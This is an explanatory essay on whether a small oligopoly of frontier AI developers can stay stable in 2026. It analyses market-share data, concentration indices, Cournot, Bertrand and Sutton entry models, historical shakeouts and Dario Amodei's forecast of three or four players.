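# Can a few AI developers stay in balance? The economics of an oligopoly at the AI frontier

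## What is a balance among a few AI developers, and is there one now?

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is the most capable on the market or at most a few months behind. Few companies qualify. At the end of 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold the top places in independent rankings and take most of the money businesses spend on AI models. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is growing fast from a small base. Several Chinese developers are some months behind, and most of them publish their models as files that anyone with the hardware can run.

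Economists call a market with only a few sellers an oligopoly. Some oligopolies last for generations, while others shrink to a single firm or split into many. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects the one at the AI frontier to last. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicted "three, maybe four" players, the same number he sees in cloud computing. He argued that monopolies such as Facebook grow out of network effects, where each new user makes the service more valuable to the others, while small groups of firms form where entry is very expensive and takes rare skills. Even an outsider with $100 billion to spend would have to bet that it could do everything the incumbents have learned to do, and its arrival would lower the profits that attracted it. Amodei added that models differ from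 one another more than cloud services do, and that a few sellers of such products can keep some profit, as in the textbook case of Cournot competition. His forecast is specific enough to check, but he is not a neutral forecaster, since his own company is one of the three or four and he told Patel that his lawyers never want him to say the word "monopoly".

### From chips to applications

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 OECD policy brief, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: specialised chips, cloud infrastructure, data, foundation models and applications. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Cloud companies buy the chips, house them in data centres and rent out the computing power. The three largest had 74% of the world market that year. Developers use this computing power to train foundation models, general-purpose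 systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, on large amounts of text, code and images. Applications use these models for particular tasks, such as writing software or reviewing contracts.

Some firms work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs one of the big clouds, trains the Gemini models and offers them through its search engine and phones. Anthropic and OpenAI started as model developers and rent much of their computing from others. A firm with a strong position in several layers can hurt a rival that works in only one by denying it chips or computing, or by blocking its access to customers. Competition lawyers call this foreclosure, and the OECD lists it among the risks in four of the five layers. The number of model developers therefore depends partly on what suppliers and distributors decide.

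A frontier developer sells access to its model, either as a finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets the customer's own software send requests to the model. Finished products are usually sold by subscription, while API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. The two top-ranked models of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have the same list price: $8 for every million tokens the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports these prices in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). List prices are a poor guide to the final bill, though, because some models write far more than others to finish the same task. Fable 5.2 produced 275 million tokens on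 the firm's standard set of tasks, against a median of about 73 million.

Either product involves a large sunk cost, which is money the developer cannot recover if it leaves the market. A finished training run is the clearest example. The developer pays for it before the first sale, and a rival's better model can make it nearly worthless within months.

### What would count as a balance

In an oligopoly, each seller has to consider how the others will respond. OpenAI, for example, has to think about what Anthropic and Google will do next before it cuts its prices or brings forward a release. A wheat farmer can ignore the neighbours when deciding what to plant, because no single farm affects the price.

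A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Frontier AI has at least one feature of such a market, which is that developers duplicate training costs when each trains its own model. Let *F* be the cost of training a model and *c* the cost of serving one unit of use. One developer can supply a total quantity *Q* for *F* + *cQ*, while two developers who each train a model need 2*F* + *cQ* for the same output. The extra *F* is pure duplication if the models are interchangeable, but they are not quite, since a second model may be better at some tasks. Competition between the developers may also have made both models better and cheaper. Duplicated training costs are therefore a reason to expect few developers, but they do not prove that only one can survive.

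An oligopoly of AI developers is in balance as long as none of three things happens. One developer's models could pull so far ahead that rivals can no longer close the gap in the usual few months. A frontier developer could go bankrupt, sell itself to a competitor or stop training top models. Or many companies could come to offer models nearly as good as the best.

A balance can end in collapse, where only one developer remains or one is far ahead of all the others, or in dissolution, where many sellers offer near-equal models at prices close to cost. Conditions that help prevent one outcome can contribute to the other, which makes a balance harder to keep than it may sound. Very high training costs keep new competitors out, but they also strain the weaker developers. Easy copying of a leader's methods helps a struggling developer recover, but it also lets new competitors in.

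These conditions don't require equal market shares or a fixed ranking. The leader may change every month, and one developer may sell twice as much as the next, as long as the others remain close enough to catch up.

### Who gets the money

Developers publish little data for directly comparing their sales of model access, so estimates come from surveys, payment records and trading platforms. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a Californian venture capital firm's report on business spending, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%. According to 岳's *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, the figures draw on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at US businesses, which the polling company Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September 2026.

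Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and the page that carries the report also has a banner congratulating Anthropic on its stock market listing. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but sampling may be as big a problem. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive in its data. A random sample of 400 businesses would include about four of these heavy spenders. Unless the pollsters deliberately sought out more of them, a few answers could greatly change the reported market shares.

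Kharazian works at Ramp, which handles corporate cards and expenses and can therefore see what its customers pay. In October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. The gap between the first two is about 4 points here and 24 points in Menlo's figures, but the two sources count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any payment above zero, so one employee's monthly subscription counts as much as a contract worth millions. Both sets of figures can be right if Anthropic's customers each spend more, which would fit the firm's strength among software engineers, whose departments account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can classify.

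Many businesses in Ramp's data paid both Anthropic and OpenAI, an overlap that market shares don't show. Only 56.8% of the businesses paid any AI company, but the percentages that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. That is half of all those that paid any AI company. Customers who already have accounts with two suppliers can move work between them without much trouble, so a lead that rests on such customers is less secure than it looks.

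Such customers can move quickly, as changes in share on OpenRouter show. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. Among the four main American sellers of closed models (models whose parameters the developer does not release), Anthropic had a 68% share in June, according to Zhang (2026), *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*. By September OpenAI had almost caught up, with 39% to Anthropic's 40%. A new model, Claude Opus 5.5, lifted Anthropic back to 52%, and then Google rose from 19% to 34% in two weeks of November with Gemini 4 Neon. On 30 November customers spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

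These swings probably overstate what happens elsewhere. People choose OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, whereas a bank that has signed a yearly contract and completed a security review will not change supplier in two weeks. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), the company's report on a year of its own traffic, cautions that the platform is not the whole market. OpenRouter's data is also not a fully independent check on Menlo, which has invested in OpenRouter too.

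The sources agree that Anthropic and OpenAI were the two leading sellers to businesses for most of 2026, but they differ on who comes third. Google is fading in Menlo's figures and surging in OpenRouter's, while Kharazian expects SpaceXAI to join the two leaders as a third contender. Although Google's share fell from 21% to 9% in Menlo's figures, its sales still rose if the market for model access grew by a factor of more than 2.3 over the year. The broader total that Menlo tracks, all business spending on deploying AI, grew 5.4-fold, to an annual rate of $177 billion. In a market growing that fast, a developer can lose more than half its share without being in danger of leaving.

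### What the concentration index shows

Competition authorities summarize market shares in a single number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of a market, for an index of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. The index approaches zero in a market of many small sellers and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

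Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the U.S. Department of Justice treats a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The guidelines remain in force, and the FTC, which also reviews mergers, confirmed in February 2025 that it would keep using them.

Menlo's shares for 2026 give 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, more than twice the threshold. The remaining 5% of the market could add at most 25 points, if one company held all of it. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is easier to picture.

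| Market | Shares (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | 40, 27, 21 | 2,770 | 3.6 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 55, 31, 9 | 4,067 | 2.5 |
| Three equal firms | 33.3 each | 3,333 | 3 |
| Four equal firms | 25 each | 2,500 | 4 |
| Five equal firms | 20 each | 2,000 | 5 |

The lower rows show that the threshold cannot separate a healthy balance from a failing one. Five firms of equal size produce an index of 2,000, so a market with three, four or five developers counts as highly concentrated however evenly they divide it. American regulators use the threshold to decide which mergers to treat with suspicion.

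The change over time is more informative. By Menlo's figures, the market went in one year from the equivalent of three and a half equal firms to two and a half, and Anthropic's growth accounts for all of the rise in concentration. Anthropic's larger share added 1,425 points to the concentration index and OpenAI's added 232, while Google's decline subtracted 360. Another year like this would start to look like the leader pulling away from the other developers, at least in sales.

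Which developer leads also depends on how one defines the market. Menlo counts dollars, but if one counts tokens on OpenRouter, the leader is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes, handled 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November, and DeepSeek had 65% of open-weight use that month, by Zhang's account. Together the two figures give DeepSeek about half of the platform's traffic. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money, because open-weight models are so much cheaper.

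### How long a lead lasts

Market shares describe a single moment. Two markets could both have shares of 55%, 31% and 9%, and therefore the same concentration index of 4,067, even if their histories were very different. Suppose the same firm had led the first market for ten years, while the lead in the second had changed every quarter. Only the first market should worry someone who fears that the balance will collapse.

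The OECD counted 9 language model developers with 22 active models in January 2024, and 47 developers with 453 active models in April 2026. Most of these developers are far from the top. To find the ones that matter to buyers, the OECD's economists plot every model by price and quality and keep those that no other model beats on both. They call the resulting line the AI Economic Frontier. Two developers had a model on it three years ago, and eight do now. A model stays on the line for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces it. The OECD describes the market as both highly oligopolistic and highly contested in its technological leadership.

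The eight developers on this line are not necessarily all frontier developers, because a cheap model of middling ability can be on it if nothing else offers as much for the same price. The count also depends on how price is measured. The OECD uses the price per token. Artificial Analysis drew a similar line in November using the cost of completing a task, and found only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on it, with OpenAI holding most of the places.

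On ability alone the field is narrower still, and scores change quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October Anthropic led with a score of 58, followed by OpenAI with 57 and Google with 50. Three weeks later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. Google was still third, but its score was now higher than Anthropic's had been in October, and the gap between first and third had shrunk from eight points to five.

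Even the ranking of the top models depends on who designs the test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect advanced models to be worth most, including chip design, biology, finance and law. They also judged it poor at software engineering and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. When the best model depends on the kind of work, several developers can lead at once. There is no clear sign in this evidence that one developer is far ahead of the rest, but public rankings cover only models that testers can use, and a developer may be further ahead with an unreleased model.

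### The Chinese developers

The case for a dissolution rests mainly on Chinese companies. Seven of the ten most-used developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter are Chinese, and they account for 83% of the year's open-weight use, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026). 岳 reports that in Menlo's survey, Chinese models received 89% of US businesses' spending on open models, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi, 15% for DeepSeek and 11% for Zhipu's GLM. Meta's Llama, the most popular American open model, received 7%.

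It makes sense to treat these developers as a separate group because law and policy on both sides keep the Chinese and American markets apart, and because their models are still less capable. Their best model on the October index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader. The gap was 3 points before Artificial Analysis revised the index to rely mostly on private tests or held-back answers. This may mean that these developers do better on questions they have had a chance to study, and that earlier comparisons overstated their models' ability.

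But buyers may not need the best model. In January Anthropic took 76% of what OpenRouter's customers spent on coding, the most lucrative use of AI so far. By November, according to Zhang, its share of that spending had fallen to 39%, while Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek together had 34%, up from 4% a year before. OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, though. In Menlo's broader survey, open models fell from 6% to 4% of business spending on models, even as their share of use rose from 11% to 19%. The followers are still winning the cheap work in most companies, but on OpenRouter they have begun to win some of the expensive work too.

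So there was a balance among three developers in the autumn of 2026, with the strongest pressure coming from developers below them. The balance was very new, since Google came close to the other two only in November, and SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses grew by more than half in October alone. Amodei's forecast of "three, maybe four" fits the market at the end of the year, but he was predicting where the industry would settle, and the evidence for that so far covers only months.

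## Why might the number of leading developers settle at three to five?

Amodei expects few developers because entry is so expensive. In economists' models of entry, companies enter a market until the next one can't expect to earn back its entry cost. Polo (2019), in *Entry games and free entry equilibria*, writes this as two conditions: with *n* firms in the market, each earns at least the entry cost *F*, and with *n* + 1 firms, each would earn less than *F*. For a given entry cost, the number of firms depends on how fast profits fall as more firms enter.

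### How many developers a market can pay for

In Cournot competition each firm decides how much to sell, and the price settles where buyers take all of it. Suppose customers spend a fixed total *S* on AI models each year, and serving one unit of use costs *c*. A developer that sells one more unit gains the price *p*, but it also pushes the market price down slightly and so loses a little on everything else it sells. With *n* equal developers, that loss comes to *p*/*n*. Each developer expands until *p* − *p*/*n* = *c*, which leaves a margin of *p*/*n* on every unit. Its sales are *S*/*n*, and one *n*th of that is profit, so it earns *S*/*n*² before paying *F*. Entry stops when *S*/*n*² has fallen to about *F*, which gives

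*n* = √(*S*/*F*), rounded down.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, take this formula from the economist John Sutton. As a hypothetical example, if customers spend $200 billion a year and staying at the frontier costs each developer $10 billion a year, spending is 20 times the cost. The square root of 20 is about 4.5, so the market has room for four developers.

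| Developers | Each earns before *F* | Each earns after *F* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| 3 | $22.2 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 4 | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 5 | $8.0 billion | −$2.0 billion |

If a fifth developer entered, all five would lose money, so it stays out. If *S* quadruples to $800 billion and *F* stays the same, the market can support eight developers. If *F* also quadruples, to $40 billion, the number returns to four. The number depends only on the ratio of *F* to *S*, and a fairly wide range of ratios supports three to five developers, from an *F* of about 3% of *S* to about 11%.

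The table also shows why high fixed costs alone do not imply a single firm. Even if one developer could serve the market more cheaply than two, a second considers only its own profits and will enter if it expects to earn more than *F*. In this example, the market has room for two developers unless *F* exceeds $50 billion, a quarter of total customer spending.

The number of developers the market can support depends heavily on how hard they compete on price. In Bertrand competition, where firms undercut one another on identical products, two sellers are enough to drive the price down to marginal cost. Neither could then recover *F*, so only one would enter. Milder competition leaves room for more firms, and Polo notes that a cartel leaves room for more still. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of the market for foundation models, cited observers who thought the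 leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models, and judged the competition close to Bertrand. If prices stayed that low, √(*S*/*F*) would overestimate the number of developers.

### Why a bigger market may not bring more developers

So far *F* has been fixed, like the price of a factory of the smallest workable size. But AI developers choose how much to spend on a model, and they take one another's spending into account. Sutton calls such spending an endogenous sunk cost. His book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) draws on studies of twenty food and drink markets in six countries, where this spending was mostly on advertising. A later book covers industries that depend on research. The reasoning is similar in both. A better product wins more customers in a larger market, so firms have reason to spend more on improving their products. Rivals have to match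 that spending or lose customers. *F* then rises along with *S*, so the market grows without making room for more firms.

Polo analyzes a simple version of the theory. The price is fixed, and each firm spends an amount *A* on making its product more attractive. Its market share is *A*^γ divided by the sum of *A*^γ over all firms. The exponent γ measures how strongly buyers respond to this spending, so a firm that spends twice as much as a rival sells 2^γ times as much. Each firm raises *A* until another dollar of spending brings in only a dollar of profit. If γ is 1 or less, the number of firms grows without limit as the market grows. If γ is more than 1, the number can never exceed γ/(γ − 1), no matter how large the market gets.

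The ceiling is three firms if γ is 1.5, four if it is 1.33, and five if it is 1.25. These values are close together. A firm that spends twice as much as a rival gets 2.8 times the rival's sales in the three-firm case and 2.4 times in the five-firm case. Nobody seems to have measured γ for AI models, so the theory does not single out three to five, but it explains how a number that low could persist in an enormous market. Fewer firms than the ceiling may survive for other reasons. The model also implies that as the market grows, the survivors end up putting nearly all of their gross profit back into the race.

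The number of firms can even fall as a market grows. In Ford and Stern's worked example, the number rises to about three, then slowly declines once the firms start to compete on quality. Buyers still gain, because quality improves faster than prices rise. Etro (2014) finds the same rise and fall when firms spend on research that lowers their costs.

*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) also finds a limit on the number of firms, but derives it from price competition. In its model, every buyer agrees on which product is best, but richer buyers will pay more for quality. Improving a product takes research, but making one more unit of the better product costs little extra. If all firms charged only their unit cost, every buyer would therefore choose the best product. The makers of the best products charge more than that, but competition among them lowers their prices until no buyer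 wants an inferior product at any price that covers its unit cost, and its maker has to leave. The maximum number of firms depends on buyers' tastes and the spread of their incomes. A larger market or lower fixed costs would not raise it.

Shaked and Sutton's one exception is that any number of firms can sell an identical, lower-quality product at unit cost, as long as they have no fixed costs to recover. Companies that host open-weight models are in roughly this position, since someone else has paid for the training.

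### Does AI fit the theory?

For Sutton's theory to apply, money has to buy better models and customers have to pay for them. There is good evidence for the first condition. Scaling laws, which are regularities found by AI researchers, predict how much a model improves when more computing is used to train it. Korinek and Vipra point out that these laws make a large investment less risky, and report that the computing used for leading models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew about threefold a year.

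Training a leading AI model was still relatively cheap a few years ago. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. The blogger tmychow, in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $63 million. Such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one, so the full cost was higher. Extending the trend in the days of GPT-4.5, tmychow projected that a training run in 2028 would cost about $19 billion and need a data centre costing between $152 billion and $304 billion to build. Even the low end of that range would have taken all of Microsoft's cash plus a year of its free cash flow, so tmychow expected only a few developers to get that far.

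Customers have also been willing to pay for quality. Menlo Ventures estimates that the frontier developers' share of business spending on deploying AI rose from 50% to 69% in a year, even though much cheaper open-weight models were available.

The growth of the market offers a rough test of whether *F* rises with *S*. Businesses now spend $177 billion a year on deploying AI, about 21 times the $8.5 billion that Menlo estimates for 2024. In November 2024, four developers were close together at the top of the public leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used. If the cost of staying at the frontier had not changed since then, the square-root formula would now allow about 18. The actual number is still three or four. Entry takes time, so part of the gap may close later, but the current number is much closer to Sutton's prediction than to the 18 expected with a constant entry cost.

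Development spending may have run ahead of the market. Menlo puts deployment revenue at $1.70 for every dollar spent developing models. With customers spending $177 billion a year, that implies development spending of about $104 billion. Under Cournot competition, three equal developers would together keep a third of customers' spending as gross profit, or $59 billion, which is a little over half of what development costs. Two developers would together keep $88 billion, which still wouldn't cover it.

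This calculation is crude. It leaves out what consumers pay, and some of the $177 billion goes to companies that don't train models. More importantly, developers are spending now to sell to a larger market later. To cover $104 billion a year on Cournot margins, three developers would need customers to spend $312 billion and five would need $520 billion, or 1.8 and 2.9 times the present figure. After a year of 5.4-fold growth, neither total seems far away. But if growth slowed sharply while the developers kept raising their budgets, the market would support fewer of them than it does today.

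Korinek and Vipra likewise argue that rising investment requirements reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, pushing it towards natural monopoly, while better models enlarge the market and have the opposite effect. They left open whether costs or revenue would grow faster. For now, revenue seems to be growing faster. If the cost of a frontier model still triples every year, 5.4-fold growth in spending would raise √(*S*/*F*) by about a third. However, this compares a 15-year trend in costs with a single exceptional year of spending growth, and total development costs may be growing faster than the cost of any one training run.

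They also describe economies of scope, which means that one firm can supply several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Pre-training a general model is the large fixed cost. Adapting it to a particular use, such as health advice or checking code, adds a much smaller fixed cost, and running it costs little by comparison. A general model can therefore spread its training cost over many industries, while a specialist has to recover its costs from one. This puts niche developers at a disadvantage, but it also gives each general developer a much larger market. Economies of scope therefore raise both *S* and *F* in the formula, so they do more to explain why the survivors are generalists than why there are few of them.

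AI fits the theory less well in two respects. First, money is not the only source of better models. By tmychow's estimate, half of the gain in effective computing between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 came from better algorithms, and ideas spread quickly in California, where employers can't enforce non-compete clauses. A later developer can therefore reach a given level for less than the leader spent. Second, developers now achieve some of their quality by spending more to run their models, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and its unusually long outputs. Shaked and Sutton's ceiling requires that better products cost little more per unit. If they cost a lot more, some buyers will prefer a cheaper, weaker model, which leaves room for more sellers.

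### What small towns and large industries suggest

The best-known measurements of how competition changes with each new firm come from small American towns. Bresnahan and Reiss (1991), in *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets*, studied doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tire dealers in 202 isolated local markets. They had no data on profit margins, so they looked at how many people a town needed to support one firm, two firms and so on. If competition from a second dentist lowers prices, each dentist needs more patients to cover the same costs, so a town needs more than twice as many people to support two dentists as to support one.

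A town needed about twice as many people per doctor to support two doctors as to support one. A third doctor raised that number by roughly a tenth, and a fourth did not raise it. Most other trades followed a similar pattern, although for plumbers even the second firm made little difference. Nearly all the change in competition came with the second and third firms, and once a market had three to five firms, adding another had little effect on it.

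The towns had room for more firms than Cournot competition predicts. Under the square-root formula, the market needed per firm rises by half when a third firm joins and by another third when a fourth does. If AI developers behave like the firms in the towns, the formula underestimates the room for a fourth or fifth developer, at least as long as *F* stays fixed. But an AI developer may be able to win most of the market by far outspending its rivals on research, which a small-town dentist can't do. The study is therefore better evidence about how a few firms behave than about how many AI developers will survive.

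Buyers may still pay more with three firms than with thirty. When Bresnahan and Reiss phoned tire dealers for prices, they found that tires cost about 8% less in towns with five dealers than in towns with one, and another 20% less in the San Francisco Bay Area, which had many dealers. Prices levelled off at three to five dealers, but well above the competitive level.

In 1976 Bruce Henderson, the founder of the consulting firm BCG, proposed the "rule of three and four", under which a stable, competitive market never has more than three significant firms, and the largest has no more than four times the share of the smallest. He based it on the experience curve, the tendency of a firm's costs to fall as it gains share and volume. Two firms of nearly equal size have a strong incentive to compete for share, because the winner gains volume and lowers its costs, and they tend to keep competing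 until one is about twice as big as the other. A firm with less than a quarter of the leader's share has such high costs that it only breaks even at prices that are very profitable for the leader, so it stops investing. Shares of roughly 4:2:1 satisfy both conditions and leave no room for a fourth firm.

Henderson had not tested the rule rigorously. BCG (2012) later did, with data on more than 10,000 companies in nearly 450 industries. From 1976 to 2009, an average of 78% of industries had one, two or three firms that each held more than a tenth of the market. That supports a maximum of three, although the figure includes monopolies. The rule did not seem to hold in fast-changing industries such as software. BCG suggests that new technology in these industries shifts the advantage before the largest firm can benefit from its lower costs.

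The AI market now breaks the rule, since Anthropic's share of spending on model access is six times Google's by Menlo's figures. A year earlier, the largest of the three shares was less than twice the smallest, well within the limit. Henderson's reasoning implies that Google should be giving up, but it has released a series of models that brought it close to the leaders, and it can pay for them out of its other businesses. His rule covers stable markets, which he thought could take many years to form, so an exception in a market that has just grown fivefold is weak evidence against it. The rule is also a poor reason to expect exactly three developers.

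### Who has entered and left since 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technical lead with GPT-4. According to figures cited by Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of that year, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Google had 7%. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outscored the original GPT-4. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic ranked first to fourth, and users who compared answers preferred OpenAI's best model to Anthropic's only 58% of the time.

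The quickest entrant was xAI, the forerunner of today's SpaceXAI. Elon Musk founded it in March 2023, and 17 months later it had one of the three best models. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the frontier is open to anyone willing to spend enough. But few people can spend as much as Musk, and xAI was also helped by its close ties to X, the social network Musk already owned.

Several smaller developers left during 2024 without going bankrupt. In March, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was a major reason for all three deals. Adept had specialised in models that operate software tools, and tmychow lists other specialists, such as Magic in very long documents and Cohere in business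 users. If economies of scope are as large as Korinek and Vipra believe, specialising offers little protection, because the next general model may do the same job.

All four developers that led in November 2024 are still competing two years later, although Anthropic has moved from fourth place to first. Meta has also become a stronger competitor. The leading group has therefore kept nearly the same members, and the many new developers in the OECD's count rank below it.

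Many young industries go through a crowded phase like this before most of the firms disappear, a pattern the economist Steven Klepper called a shakeout. Klepper and Simons (1997), in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms*, examine four American industries in which the number of firms rose and then dropped sharply: cars, tires, televisions and penicillin. Klepper notes that by 1930 Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80% of the US car market. Beraja and Buera (2026) find that several digital industries have concentrated rapidly as they matured.

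Economists disagree about what causes shakeouts. One explanation, close to Sutton's, is that large firms do more research because they can apply the results to more units, so they improve faster and drive out the small ones. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* instead traces the tire shakeout of the 1920s to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, and to the firms that failed to adopt new technology. If size determines which AI developers survive, the smaller ones should fall steadily further behind. If a single invention can cause a shakeout, a large developer could also fail unless it can copy the new method in time.

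By the OECD's count, the AI industry as a whole is still in the build-up phase. A smaller shakeout may already have begun at the frontier with the deals of 2024, but it has not yet removed any of the four leaders. The shakeout in chipmaking, which tmychow uses as a comparison, took much longer. In the early 2000s, 26 manufacturers could make the most advanced chips. By 2020 only three could, because each new generation needed a more expensive factory. The number did not settle at three, and by tmychow's account only TSMC is still at the frontier.

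## Can the leaders stay profitable with cheaper followers close behind?

The square-root formula allows for several developers only because it assumes that each can charge well above the cost of serving its customers. Amodei thinks they can, but the price cuts of 2026 and the spread of cheap open-weight models give reason to doubt it.

### What a few sellers can charge

Under Bertrand competition, the price *p* equals *c*, the cost of serving one unit, whether there are two developers or ten. Under Cournot competition, the price depends on the number of developers, *n*. If customers spend a fixed total, the condition *p* − *p*/*n* = *c* gives *p* = *c* × *n*/(*n* − 1).

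| Developers | Cournot price | Share of the price left after serving costs | Bertrand price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 × *c* | 50% | *c* |
| 3 | 1.50 × *c* | 33% | *c* |
| 4 | 1.33 × *c* | 25% | *c* |
| 5 | 1.25 × *c* | 20% | *c* |
| 10 | 1.11 × *c* | 10% | *c* |

The Cournot margins would be higher if customers cared less about price. In general the margin is 1/(*n*ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which total use grows when the price falls by 1%. Constant total spending means ε is 1.

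In his interview with Patel, Amodei compared the industry to a Cournot market of a few firms, each with limited money to invest, part of which goes to research. Running a trained model is cheap, so margins over serving costs are high. The firms push up one another's research budgets, but he said margins don't fall to zero as long as three of them act independently and rationally.

Patel replied that three firms already led the industry and none of them made a profit. Amodei answered with an example in round numbers. A developer trains a model for $1 billion. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. That same year, though, the developer spends $10 billion training the successor, so the company loses $7 billion that year even though each model is profitable. Amodei expects the losses to end when training budgets level off,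 because the developer will then spend about as much on the next model as it did on the current one.

He also described a developer that has reached this point. It spends $100 billion a year on computing, half on research and half on serving customers. Customers pay it $150 billion, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Such a developer is profitable when its gross margin, the share of revenue left after serving costs, is larger than the share of its computing spending that goes to research. In this example, the margin is two-thirds and the research share is half. Amodei doubts that competition would drive the research share much higher, because research has diminishing returns, and after the first $50 billion, another $20 billion buys only a slightly better model.

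In the textbook Cournot case, three equal sellers keep a third of their revenue after serving costs, and four keep a quarter, so developers that used half their computing for research would lose money. To avoid this, they would have to do less research or offer models different enough from one another that each developer could charge more than the table implies. Amodei thinks the models do differ, even in the kinds of coding they are good at. His forecast of a profitable industry therefore depends more on those differences than on the number of sellers.

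Patel's second objection was that a developer that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins because it no longer had the best model. How much a developer can charge depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose a follower does a task at a cost of $1 and charges $1 for it. If buyers would pay $3 more for the leader's better work, the leader can charge up to $4. Once the follower catches up, the leader can charge only $1, even if it was the only leader.

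Amodei disagreed, citing the high cost of entry. But that cost keeps out firms that want to lead. The followers are already in the market, and they don't have to overtake a leader to shrink its margin.

### When computing is scarce

Developers quote prices per token and can change them overnight, which looks more like Bertrand competition than Cournot. But they also have to order computing capacity long before they sell it. In *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes* (1983), David Kreps and José Scheinkman analyzed firms that first build capacity and then compete on price, and found that they charge the Cournot price even though they are free to undercut one another.

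Suppose customers spend $120 billion a year, a data centre costs $1 billion a year, and two developers have 30 data centres each. With all 60 in use, each data centre brings in $2 billion, twice its cost, and each developer has revenue of $60 billion. If one developer cuts its price by 5%, it attracts more customers but has no capacity to serve them, so its revenue falls to $57 billion. If it raises its price by 5%, it loses enough customers that its revenue also falls to $57 billion. If it expands to 40 data centres, the extra capacity pushes the price down and its profit falls from $30 billion to $28.6 billion.

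The result depends on which customers the cheaper seller serves when it can't serve them all. Carl Davidson and Raymond Deneckere showed in 1986 that under other plausible assumptions about this, firms build more capacity and prices fall below the Cournot level. The result also depends on firms not overbuilding. If each developer in the example had 60 data centres, each data centre would bring in only what it cost.

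AI developers do commit to computing capacity early. Anthropic arranges long-term computing 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). But their capacity is less rigid than in the theory. A developer can move computing from research to customers, as Amodei told Patel, or make its models more efficient so that the same chips serve more people. It can also rent more at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for computing on short-term contracts, at prices well above those of its multi-year deals (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). So computing was scarce, but part of the gain from scarcity went to the companies that rented it out.

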